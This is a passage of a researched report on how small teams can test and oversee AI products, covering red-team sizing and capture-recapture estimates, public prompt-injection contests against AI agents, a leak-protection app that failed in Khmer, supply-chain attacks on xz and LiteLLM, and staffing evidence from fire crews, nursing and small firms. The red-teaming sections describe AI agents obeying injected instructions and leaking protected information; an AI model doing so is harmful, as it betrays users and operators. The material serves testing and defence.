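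Nielsen and Landauer also calculated how many testers to hire, reasoning that another tester is worth paying for as long as the faults she is likely to find are worth more than she costs. On their figures, the best number was seven to nine testers for a small project and 20 or 21 for a very large one, where they valued each fault found at $200,000. The benefit per dollar was highest with only three or four testers, which may be why tiny test teams look so efficient. But at an L of 0.31, three testers miss a third of the faults.

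### Why AI systems are harder to search

The formula uses one average L for all faults, so it overestimates how many a small team will find when some are harder to find than others. Suppose half the faults in a chatbot have an L of 0.60 and half have an L of 0.02. The average is still 0.31, so the formula predicts that five testers will find 84% of the faults. They would actually find 99% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 54% altogether.

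Nielsen and Landauer's data contain signs of this problem. In one study, 15 people found 145 faults in a package of office software, and 76 of those were found by only one person. Under the fitted formula, that number would have been only about 50 if all the faults had been equally easy to find. Earlier research that Nielsen and Landauer cite found that serious interface faults tended to be easier to find than minor ones. We can't count on that with AI, because developers usually train their models to refuse the obvious dangerous requests, which leaves the less obvious ones.

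Testers also differ in skill. Three groups looked for faults in the same telephone banking system. L was 0.21 for non-specialists, 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for people who knew both usability and that kind of system. At that rate, three testers from the last group would find about 15 of the system's 16 known faults. The fitted curve for the non-specialists levelled off at about 12, so adding more of them would probably not have uncovered the rest. This is good evidence for small expert teams, provided their expertise matches the product.

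When it doesn't match, extra testers of the same kind add nothing. If a failure appears only in Khmer, L is zero for anyone who doesn't know the language, so a hundred such testers would still miss it. The formula also assumes that testers search independently, but close colleagues tend to overlook the same things, as they do in safety reviews.

AI models can also answer the same question differently each time. If a question produces a harmful answer one time in 20, a tester has to ask it 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing one. Software is well suited to this repetition. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated testing generally did better at systematic search, while people sometimes did better at problems that needed creativity.

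Finally, the system changes after the test. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 80 clinicians, students and technical staff wrote 376 medical prompts. The researchers gave them to four versions of ChatGPT and judged 20.1% of the 1,504 answers inappropriate. For 81 of the prompts, GPT-3.5, the oldest version, gave an acceptable answer but a newer one did not. Each version answered each prompt only once, so some of these reversals may be chance, and all four versions are now old. Still, even a team that tests one version thoroughly can't assume that its findings hold for the next.

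### Estimating what nobody has found

A team can get some idea of how much it has missed by comparing its members' lists. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations they can't fully see. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that they catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch another group. If a third of the second group have tags, the first catch probably took about a third of the population.

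Suppose Ana and Ben test a chatbot separately. Ana finds 20 failures and Ben finds 15, with five on both lists. Ana found five of Ben's 15, or a third, so she probably found about a third of all the failures, which makes 60. In symbols, with n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists and m for the number of failures on both,

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Together they have found 30 different failures, so about 30 remain undiscovered. Statisticians often prefer Chapman's version for small numbers, which is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1. It gives a total of 55 failures, so 25 remain. Nielsen and Landauer's formula, applied to the same two lists, gives a total of 61.

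The method needs counts of what only Ana found, what only Ben found, and what both found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out the same requirement for pairs of inspectors. A small team loses this information if it posts each discovery in a shared chat as it goes, because Ben will stop looking for anything Ana has already reported.

If Ana tests in English and Ben in Yoruba, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the method to links between mathematical results, notes that the estimate will be too low if some items are easier to find than others.

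That opposite effect is the dangerous one for a safety team, and it can be large. Suppose a chatbot has 10 easy failures, which each tester has a 90% chance of finding, and 90 hard ones, which each has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each tester finds 13.5 failures, and 8.3 of them are on both lists. The estimated total is then 22 failures. Having found about 19, the two testers would conclude that three remain, when the true number is 81. Two testers with the same blind spots would be misled in the same way. A large estimate is therefore a good reason to keep testing, but a small one is weak evidence that the product is safe.

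Very small teams also get unstable estimates. In Nielsen and Landauer's data, estimates based on two or three testers varied widely. With four testers, the standard deviation of the estimates was 21% of the number of faults observed, and with five it was 11%. A single tester has no second list to compare with. Researchers have begun to adapt the method to AI. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses it to estimate how much of an AI agent's activity is missing from its logs.

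### What hundreds of testers found

Public contests show what far more testers can find. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and all 22 models failed repeatedly, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest on the same platform. 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (about 3%) succeeded. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, since participants could see the whole conversation they were trying to disrupt. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the success rates matter less here than how the successes were spread among the participants.

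About 0.5% of the roughly 12,000 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios used in the main rounds. At a 0.5% success rate, three testers making 100 attempts each would have succeeded once or twice on average, so they would have missed nearly all of the 13 vulnerable scenarios and might have thought the model was almost unbreakable.

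The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of slowing. This suggests that a team can partly make up for its small size by testing for longer, although people may not have been discovering new weaknesses by the end, because the same weakness can produce many successes. If L is 0.02 for one day's work, three people testing for 33 days come close to the 87% that a hundred people reach in one day, as long as they keep having new ideas, but few small companies will delay a release for that long.

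The 50 most active participants in the contest, 11% of the total, made about 88% of the attempts and had about 88% of the successes. If a company hired only three people who worked at the pace of this group, they would need about 19 times as long as the contest took to make as many attempts.

A company also can't easily know in advance which three testers to hire. Dziemian and colleagues looked for methods that worked on several models and scenarios with little change, and found five families of them. Four of the five each came from a single participant in the contest. One of these worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company that picked three of the 464 participants at random would have had a 2.6% chance of including any of those four. Others might have found the same methods eventually.

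Open recruitment can help find such people. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe an American exercise in autumn 2024 that any adult resident could join. It enrolled 457 people, and the organisers chose testers for a later in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. Kennedy and colleagues favour public exercises partly because they think company testers are often too alike and rely too much on the developer's idea of harm. *Reality Check* (2025) proposes that experts look for deep-seated weaknesses while the public looks for uses that experts wouldn't anticipate.

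The argument is plausible, but these exercises can't show how much of the benefit comes from the testers' variety and how much from their number. None of the contests was designed as a direct test, which would give the same system to three experts and to a large mixed group for the same total hours, then compare the distinct failures each found.

### Languages and specialist knowledge

The evidence for using varied testers is strongest on language. Many products are available worldwide, but *Anecdoctoring* (2025) notes that testers work disproportionately in English. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and more than 300 other people took part online. The experts posed as ordinary users and looked for stereotypes in four models' answers, in English and in their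 own languages.

Testers collected 1,335 biased answers in half a day, 69.4% of them in regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. IMDA warns that the testers' language skills influenced this split. They may have tried harder in the languages they knew best. India's experts wanted to test for bias about caste and South Korea's for bias about physical appearance, which a small team elsewhere might not have thought of.

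A 2026 red-teaming round, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries, tested whether simulated apps would leak protected information. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one app that withstood a participant's attempts in English for 1.09 hours, then failed immediately in Khmer. This is a single case, but an English-speaking team could have tested the app for a whole morning and wrongly concluded that it was secure.

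GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikornbank submitted a staff-benefits chatbot for testing and expected a routine check. Testers tried it in Thai, romanised Thai, English and a mixture of Thai and English. In Thai, the chatbot named particular shares in a way that users could have taken for investment advice.

Small companies will struggle to cover many languages themselves. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that qualified testers are particularly scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and that the standard sets of test questions are only in English. Open contests can reach people whom a company of seven would never hire. In Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026), 320 participants submitted 42,329 attempts in a month for a $5,000 prize fund.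 In *Going PLACES* (2026), a project on image generators, testers recruited locally in the Global South wrote prompts in 25 to 55 languages per dataset, compared with 21 in an earlier open collection.

Specialist knowledge matters because testers have to recognise failures as well as provoke them. One answer in Chang and colleagues' exercise was a script for a psychiatrist whose patient had not refilled a prescription. In the script, the psychiatrist told the patient's assistant about the patient's depression. A programmer might see only a kind and helpful message and miss the breach of confidentiality that a clinician would see. Personal experience can also help testers recognise failures. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites a finding that members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than other people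 did.

Professional red teams seem to have little expertise outside computer science. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most testers employed by companies have limited proficiency in language, culture, law or ethics. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on interviews with 22 practitioners, none of whom reported working with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. Large companies can have this gap too, so hiring more engineers wouldn't necessarily close it.

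### What a team of three can cover

Three competent testers can test well for known failures. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update, but once a company knows about such a failure, a few people can write questions that reveal it and run them on every new version. Three testers can also find most of the common failures. If each has a 60% chance of finding a given failure, together they have a 94% chance. Even this much testing takes time that tiny firms may not set aside, and Nomi and Chub AI red-teamed only some of their models.

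The same three people will probably miss most rare failures. At an L of 0.02 they find 6%, and doubling the team to six raises that only to 11%. They will also miss failures in languages none of them knows, and they may not notice that a medical or legal answer is dangerous. One well-chosen outsider, such as a Khmer speaker or a nurse, is likely to help more with these gaps than several extra engineers.

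The team can also widen its search with almost no effort by changing its instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, gave AI testers 45 sets of instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions altered the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as the 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Human testers may react differently, but it would make sense to give each of the three testers different instructions instead of asking all of them to look for anything bad.

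Feffer and colleagues also point out that a red-teaming exercise can't certify that a system is free of harms the exercise's instructions never mentioned. A report from three testers should therefore list the languages and subjects that nobody tried. Otherwise the person who approves the release may think the testers tried Thai and found no failures, when nobody tested in Thai.

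## When oversight depends on one person

Testers' findings are useful only if somebody can act on them, and on a very small team only one person may be able to. Engineers call a part whose loss stops the whole system a single point of failure, and a person can become one in several ways. One person may be the only one who understands the product well enough to find what caused a harmful answer, or may hold the only password for changing the live system. The founder may have kept sole authority to stop a release. Outsiders may know only one person to contact, so a researcher who reports a flaw may hear nothing for a week.

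### How often nobody can act

If only one person can withdraw a harmful update, and that person is unreachable 10% of the time, nobody can withdraw one during 876 of the year's 8,760 hours. That averages 2.4 hours a day, which could easily result from flights, illness and a silenced phone. Adding a second person with the same power, who is also unreachable 10% of the time but independently of the first, cuts the gap to about 88 hours a year (8,760 × 0.1 × 0.1), and adding a third on the same terms cuts it to about nine.

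But colleagues' absences are usually related. They attend the same conferences, take the same public holidays and, if they live in one city, sleep at the same time. Suppose a team of three spends one week a year on a retreat with no phone signal, and each member is still absent for 876 hours a year in total. Nobody can act during the 168 hours of the retreat, and coinciding absences in the rest of the year add about five more. The whole team is then unavailable for 173 hours a year instead of nine, and adding members would hardly reduce that if they went on the retreat too. A shared employer can also remove everyone at once by closing the project. People also resign around the same time, as three senior leaders did at xAI just before the flood of Grok images.

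The calculation also assumes that each person can do the whole job. If Maria understands the system and Tom has the password, both must be reachable, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. That leaves 1,664 hours a year when nobody can act, nearly twice as many as if Maria had the password too. Small teams easily end up with this arrangement because giving each person a separate part of the work saves time.

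| Who can act | Hours a year when nobody can |
|---|---|
| One person | 876 |
| Either of two people, independent absences | 88 |
| Any of three people, independent absences | 9 |
| Any of three people, one shared week away | 173 |
| Two people, both needed | 1,664 |
| Any two of three people | 245 |

### The bus factor

The bus factor, or truck factor, is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project unable to continue. Researchers can estimate it for open-source software because the history of every change is public.

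Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, identified each file's main authors from who created it and how many changes each developer had made. They then looked for the smallest group of developers who were main authors of at least half the files. The size of that group is the bus factor. If one developer is the main author of 60 files out of 100, the bus factor is one. If three developers are the main authors of 40, 30 and 30 files, it is two.

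Of 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, 57% had a bus factor of one and another 25% had a bus factor of two. Fewer than 6% had one above five. In an earlier study of 133 popular projects, 65% had a bus factor of one or two.

In 315 of the 1,932 projects (16%), all the main developers left at some point, meaning none of them had changed the code in the year before its latest update. New developers rescued 128 of these projects (41%). In 86% of the rescues, only one new main developer arrived, so the project usually depended heavily on one person again.

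Having a second main developer seems to have helped less than it would if developers left independently. Two thirds of the losses happened in projects with a bus factor of one. By a rough calculation, about 19% of projects with one main developer lost that person, and 13% of projects with more than one lost all of them. If two developers each had an independent 19% chance of leaving, both would leave in only about 4% of projects. People may leave together because a project has become obsolete or its sponsor has lost interest. The comparison is loose because a project's bus factor changes over the years.

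The method is also rough. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), which introduced it, asked developers whether their projects would be in trouble without the people the method identified. Developers of 24 projects agreed and developers of 27 disagreed, one of them because anyone can start contributing to an open-source project. *Myth* (2024) rejects the idea that losing core developers is a critical problem. It cites a study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped contributing for a year or more. If long breaks are that common, many projects must be able to survive them.

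That is reassuring for new features, which can wait until someone returns or takes over, but much less so for a harmful release that someone has to withdraw immediately. Code history also records who wrote the software, which may be of little help in identifying who can publish it or who reads the security mail. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 developers who had taken over abandoned projects and found that lack of time and getting permission to change the code were among the main obstacles.

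These samples predate today's AI software, and AI coding tools make the measure harder to interpret. When an agent writes a file, a person who has barely read it may be listed in the history as its author. Counting contributors is no better, because even a project as busy as OpenClaw can depend on a few people for important decisions, according to the summary of Steinberger's talk.

### Attacks on the people who hold the keys

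Attackers also look for single points of failure. xz Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux, depended for years on one unpaid volunteer. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in useful contributions. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that the maintainer was slow and pressed him to share the work, although he had explained that his health limited what he could do. Jia Tan gradually became a trusted co-maintainer and in early 2024 published versions containing a hidden back door. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it that March after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the new versions.

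On paper, xz Utils had improved its bus factor from one to two by adding a second maintainer. But an exhausted maintainer has good reason to accept a capable volunteer and little time to find out who the volunteer is. Giving a deputy full publishing rights can therefore replace one risk with another, unless somebody else checks the deputy's releases.

A more recent case is LiteLLM, an open-source package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week. Attackers put malware into it twice in 2026. The malware stole passwords and did not change how any model behaved, but withdrawing a release that made a model dangerous would depend on the same people and accounts.

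In March, attackers obtained LiteLLM's credentials for PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and uploaded two infected versions of LiteLLM. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM initially suspected that the attackers had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack to an exposed token, a stored code that works like a password. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explained that every step of LiteLLM's automated build could read its long-lived publishing credentials, and that they believed a compromised security scanner had stolen those credentials. Boost Security, in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, considered that explanation likely but found no proof, and the build logs it sampled showed a clean copy of the scanner.

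The attackers also controlled the GitHub account of Krrish Dholakia, LiteLLM's chief executive, so a public warning on the project's page, the most obvious way to alert LiteLLM, in effect went to the attackers. When a researcher posted one, they used Dholakia's account to close it 61 minutes later without comment. Other accounts then buried the discussion in generic messages, which made up 293 of its 334 comments. Within a quarter of an hour, the attackers had also used Dholakia's account to make 70 of the company's private code repositories public.

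Users and PyPI were able to help without that account. Users sent PyPI 13 reports, and PyPI blocked the infected versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure fits better with Boost Security's timeline, in which the warning appeared 69 minutes after the upload and the package was still available an hour later. The infected versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times, or about 47,000 times an hour, so every delay in reaching someone with the power to act allowed more downloads.

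LiteLLM paused releases until 30 March, replaced its credentials, authorised new maintainers and advertised for a security engineer. But on 27 May the company accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and realised they had to cancel the key, but nobody did, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). In October an attacker used the key to steal a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and then tokens belonging to two engineers.

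LiteLLM had a second approval step. Normally an engineer started a release, and a special account locked to a device in the office approved it. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. Even the stricter rule might not have helped, since anyone with the owner's token could have removed it. LiteLLM (2026) first said the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls", though controls that one owner can switch off aren't independent, and it later corrected parts of that account.

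The infected version appeared at 4.40 a.m. Pacific time on 21 October. Staff noticed it shortly before six, and PyPI stopped distributing it by 6.23. Copies in another format, called Docker images, stayed up until 7.20 because the staff who were awake knew what to do but lacked access, like Maria without Tom's password, and had to wake the colleagues who had it. The security company Wiz estimated that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times (cited in Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

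At least nine people signed LiteLLM's incident reports in 2026, and by October it had a director of security. More staff would not necessarily have protected it, because the weakness was what a single account could do.

### OpenClaw after its founder joined OpenAI

On 15 February 2026, when OpenClaw was about three months old, Peter Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to transfer the project to a new independent foundation (Willison, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would continue to support it, according to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026).

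Founder Peter Steinberger's new job at OpenAI could have left OpenClaw neglected, or given OpenAI too much influence over an assistant that is also meant to work with competitors' models. Steinberger said he had brought in maintainers from several companies, partly to spread responsibility for changes and partly to avoid the impression that OpenAI controlled the project. Drawing maintainers from several companies also means that no single employer can reassign them all.

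About two months after the announcement, the foundation was nearly set up, but banking formalities were still delaying it. Steinberger compared leading it to running a company, but with less authority over the people, who were volunteers. He said it would eventually need full-time staff. By August, two of the seven maintainers GitHub introduced worked for the foundation.

The handover has gone reasonably well so far, but it has been an easy test. Steinberger stayed involved, so the project has not yet had to manage without him. It also had hundreds of thousands of admirers and a rich sponsor, and most projects run by three people have neither.

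### What the remedies cost a team of three

Three people who each work 40 hours a week for 45 weeks a year have 5,400 hours together. The estimates below are illustrative, but they show that the remedies would take very different amounts of that time.

Giving deputies authority and access takes little time, but teaching them the system takes much more. In a team of three, the founder can give both colleagues the right to withdraw a release in a single email, and everyone can read a shared inbox for safety reports. If each of them spends half a day a week learning a colleague's part of the system, the team loses 10% of its working time. Companies in some regulated industries have to accept this loss because the law requires a deputy, but a start-up can easily put off the training until somebody falls ill.

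Giving all three people the same password is easy, but any of them can leak it and nobody can tell afterwards who used it. Separate accounts are safer, and they let the team require two people to publish a release but only one to withdraw it. If each person is reachable 90% of the time and their absences are independent, the team will be unable to publish for about 245 hours a year and unable to withdraw a release for about nine. The publishing delay matters when the release is an urgent repair.

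PyPI also recommends requiring a review before publishing and using short-lived credentials issued by the system for each release. Both take time to set up but need no extra staff. The October attack showed that the team must also protect the owner's account, since whoever controls it may be able to cancel the two-person rule. The owner could use an ordinary account for daily work and secure the more powerful one with a physical key, using it only rarely. That is slower, and LiteLLM's experience suggests that a busy team will be tempted to relax such rules when it wants to release quickly.

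A procedure for withdrawing a release might take a day to write and a few hours each quarter to update. Where the team keeps it matters. During the October investigation, LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account. If the procedure had been stored only in a private folder there, almost nobody could have opened it.

People who write instructions tend to leave out whatever they do from habit, and a handover drill exposes those omissions. In the drill, the founder switches off her phone, and a colleague withdraws a harmless test release using only the written procedure. If all three people spend half a day on it each quarter, the drill takes 48 hours a year in total, less than 1% of their time. LiteLLM's team could have learned from a drill like this that the people on hand might be locked out of the Docker images.

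A successor organisation is the most demanding remedy, because it needs legal work, money and somebody who stays familiar with the product. Open-source users can copy abandoned code and carry on without one, but users of a hosted chatbot can't, because the company controls the servers and accounts. A company of three could ask a larger firm to agree in advance to take over, or at least to shut the product down safely. If no firm will agree, the team could set the service to close unless one of them confirms every few days that somebody is still in charge. This check, similar to the alarm on a ship's bridge, would take almost no effort to build, but the service would need to give users plenty of warning before closing, because suddenly losing a companion app after a missed confirmation could harm them.

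## Crew-size experiments and the accident records of small firms

Backups and drills make a team of three more dependable, but a team of six might still prevent more harm. No experiment seems to have varied the number of people overseeing an AI product and counted what went wrong. Researchers have run tests of this kind on fire crews and studied hospital wards before and after staffing changed. Accident records also allow a rougher comparison between small and large companies.

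### Fire crews of two to five

The best-controlled evidence comes from a two-storey house in Maryland that researchers built for fire experiments. *Report on Residential Fireground Field Experiments* (Averill, Moore-Merrell and colleagues, 2010) describes 24 timed runs there for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory. In each run, three engines and a ladder truck arrived one or two minutes apart, each carrying the same number of firefighters, from two to five. With a chief and an aide, the total at the scene ranged from 10 to 22 people. They did the same 22 tasks every time, from connecting to the hydrant to searching the bedrooms. The researchers ran every combination of crew size and arrival gap three times, in random order.

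Crews of four finished all the tasks seven minutes (nearly 30%) sooner than crews of two, and about five minutes sooner than crews of three. Adding a fifth person did not shorten the total time. The table gives the times for two urgent tasks, in minutes and seconds from the start of the fire.

| Firefighters per vehicle | People at the scene | Water on the fire | Rescue from an upstairs bedroom |
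|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 12:26 | 12:47 |
| 3 | 14 | 11:24 | 9:03 |
| 4 | 18 | 11:11 | 9:10 |
| 5 | 22 | 10:33 | 8:57 |

Adding a third firefighter to each vehicle made the rescue 3 minutes 44 seconds faster, and adding a fourth and fifth saved another six seconds in total. Three-person crews arriving two minutes late would still have completed the rescue before two-person crews arriving on time.

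Averill and colleagues put these times into a computer model of spreading smoke that included someone upstairs who could not walk. In a fast-growing fire, that person would have breathed well over the dose that incapacitates half the population by the time two-person crews rescued them. Larger crews reduced the dose, but it still reached a level dangerous to children and the elderly.

Doubling the crew size from two to four cut the total time by 30%, so the larger crews used about 40% more labour to do the same work. That is less efficient per hour worked, but a fire service needs speed. Some of the gain came from jobs that one person can't safely do alone. Raising a ladder takes two people, and some firefighters in the small crews tried to do it alone, against the experiment's safety rules. US rules also require two people to stand by outside before two others enter a burning building, so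 a crew of two has to wait for another vehicle. Heart rates were higher in the small crews, especially the crews of two, and stayed high for longer.

The experiment has several weak points. The firefighters normally worked in threes and fours, so lack of practice may have slowed the crews of two. They also knew their crew's size, and the firefighters' union, which has an interest in larger crews, was a research partner. For safety reasons, everyone walked through the house each day and knew where the fire would be. The researchers also controlled for differences in commanders' performance. The experiment therefore measured how fast people carry out a known plan and hardly tested how they work out what is wrong.

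The best crew size also depends on the job. *Report on High-Rise Fireground Field Experiments*, by Averill, Moore-Merrell and colleagues, describes 48 runs with a simulated fire on the tenth floor of an empty office building. Crews of three took nearly an hour to finish. Crews of four took about 12 minutes less, a fifth person saved another nine minutes, and a sixth saved two more. In the house, a fifth person had made no difference to the total time. The fire floor of the office building had 96 cubicles to search, and crews of five found the victim there 25 minutes sooner than crews of three. Adding one person to each crew tended to help more than sending extra vehicles with smaller crews.

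### Nurses and the patients they watch

Overseeing an AI product is closer to a ward nurse's work than to a fire crew's, because a nurse has several patients and must notice which of them is getting worse, while a fire crew usually faces one emergency at a time.

In July 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set minimum staffing for adult medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals. Wards had to average at least one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that the rule did not cover, using records of about 232,000 patients from before the rule began and 257,000 from two years later.

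After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with the rule (uncertainty range 5% to 16%). In the other hospitals they rose by 7%, which could be chance. Where staffing improved by one fewer patient per nurse, the odds of death fell by 7% (range 1% to 14%). *RN4CAST Australia*, the team's slides (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021), puts the number of deaths avoided at 145, or roughly one for every 1,100 patients treated in the 27 hospitals in the second period. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

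The slides also suggest that the extra nurses helped by detecting early signs that a patient was deteriorating. Before the rule, nearly a third of nurses said they had too few colleagues to do this. Where each nurse had one patient fewer, the odds of a nurse reporting too little time to do it were 13% lower. These are nurses' opinions, but they are consistent with the fall in deaths.

The state chose which hospitals the rule would cover, so this was not a randomised trial, and those hospitals may have been improving for other reasons. The staffing figures came from surveys that only 32% of nurses answered in the first round and 27% in the second. Of the 55 hospitals, 36 had enough answers for a reliable figure. Queensland's health department, which had introduced the rule, helped pay for the study. California's similar law also raised staffing, but evaluations of its effect on patients gave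 mixed results, according to *The association between higher nurse staffing standards in the fee schedules*, a study of hospital payments in Japan.

Comparing a ward with itself avoids many of the differences between hospitals. *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) covered 53 wards in three English hospitals and compared days when a ward had more of its planned staff with days when the same ward had fewer. At least one patient died on 6.2% of the 19,287 ward-days studied. An extra 12-hour shift by a registered nurse was associated with 9.6% lower odds of a death, which would reduce 6.2% to about 5.6%. The exact figure deserves little weight because the uncertainty range almost includes zero effect and this was one of 11 analyses.

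Zaranko and colleagues found no clear link between patient deaths and the total number of nurses and support workers. Support workers alone made no measurable difference, and neither did agency nurses. Agency nurses may look less useful than they are if managers call them in on the worst days, but their unfamiliarity with the ward is an equally plausible explanation. An additional senior nurse had about 2.2 times the effect of an additional junior one. A shortage of registered nurses had a clear effect only when the ward was missing more than one.

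A similar study of 138,133 patients, *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, found that each day a patient spent with fewer registered nurses than the ward's average raised the hazard of death by 3%. Studies that compare patients at one time can produce much larger effects. In *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of eight hospitals in Catalonia, patients whose wards had more than 90% of the nursing time they needed were 59% less likely to die than the rest. Part of that difference may reflect how ill the patients were, because sicker patients need more nursing and the same number of nurses covers less of their need.

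### Small firms and small sites

Accident records cover far more organisations than any experiment, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of size. *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006), a report by the American research organisation RAND, analyses 17,481 workplace deaths that US safety inspectors investigated between 1992 and 2001. It leaves out most road crashes and assaults. Manufacturing sites with fewer than 20 workers had 8.1 deaths per 100,000 workers, compared with 1.1 at sites with 1,000 or more.

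Some of that difference comes from the kind of work. Logging, which the figures count as manufacturing, is very dangerous and is done mostly at tiny sites. Without logging, the rate at the smallest sites drops to 4.9. RAND also looked at nine narrower manufacturing industries. The smallest sites had the highest death rate in eight of them, typically about five times the rate at the largest sites.

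Financial incentives and inspections may explain more of the difference by size. Insurers set a small firm's premiums with little regard to its own accident record, so preventing injuries saves it less money. Sites with fewer than 11 workers were exempt from routine inspections, and small sites had more deaths per worker linked to serious violations of safety rules. But death rates fell at least as fast at the exempt sites as at larger ones, so RAND doubted that inspecting them would have helped much. RAND also adjusted for rural location and union membership in a separate sample of manufacturers, and the pattern by size did not change. It had no data on other possible causes, such as older equipment.

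RAND also separated the size of a site from the size of the company that owned it. The table covers only manufacturing sites with fewer than 20 workers.

| Workers in the whole company | Deaths per 100,000 workers | The same, without logging |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| 20–49 | 33.1 | 21.7 |
| 50–99 | 25.8 | 25.3 |
| 100–249 | 21.4 | 22.6 |
| 250–499 | 14.7 | 14.5 |
| 500–999 | 22.2 | 21.4 |
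| 1,000 or more | 7.7 | 8.2 |

Workers at small sites were safest when the site was the whole company, and nearly as safe when it belonged to a very large one. Death rates were much higher at small sites owned by mid-sized companies. Some of these rates are based on only a few dozen deaths, but RAND found the same broad pattern in most other sectors.

The researchers could think of only one explanation, that an owner who works on site may feel more responsible for the staff than a hired manager does, and they said they had no earlier evidence for it. Christopher Nelson, one of the researchers, added in the Los Angeles Times' *Safety Seen in Small Numbers* that managing several sites can draw attention away from safety as a company grows. Companies with 1,000 or more employees can presumably afford safety departments.

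RAND's figures are the best evidence that a tiny organisation can be safe, and they lend some support to the idea that owners of small firms take responsibility for their mistakes. But they count deaths among the companies' own workers. An owner sees an employee's injury, whereas the founder of a companion app may never meet a user the app has harmed. Taking responsibility also requires the owner to regard the harm as a problem, and Nomi's reply to the user who reported its chatbot's advice on suicide suggests that some don't.

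### Small air operators

Aviation accidents are a closer parallel in one respect, because the people at risk include customers. In the United States, charter companies, air ambulances, sightseeing flights and small commuter airlines operate under Part 135, a set of rules lighter than those for the major airlines. About 550 of the roughly 1,850 Part 135 operators in 2024 relied on a single pilot or a single captain. *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* (2024), a review by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, covers 576 accidents from 2010 to 2022, 116 of them fatal. Accident rates for these operators stayed above those of the major airlines throughout that period.

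The difference can't be attributed to size alone. Air ambulances fly at short notice, at night and in bad weather, sometimes to unfamiliar landing places. In Alaska, small operators serve remote areas without the weather reports and radio coverage that airlines have elsewhere. Regulators also oversee the smallest operators least. The NTSB could not calculate an accident rate for single-pilot operators because the aviation authority doesn't estimate their flying hours separately.

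Accident comparisons also depend on the measure used. In 2011, commuter airlines had 2.3 times as many accidents per departure as the major airlines, and the gap was wider per hour flown, according to Darby (2012), in *Absolute Zero*. Commuter flights tend to be short, so an hour of flying includes more take-offs and landings, when many accidents happen. Neither group had a fatal accident in 2010 or 2011, but charter and other on-demand flights had more fatal accidents in 2011 than in any year since 2008. Commuter airlines' advantage over charter operators may come partly from flying regular routes, which makes their work more predictable.

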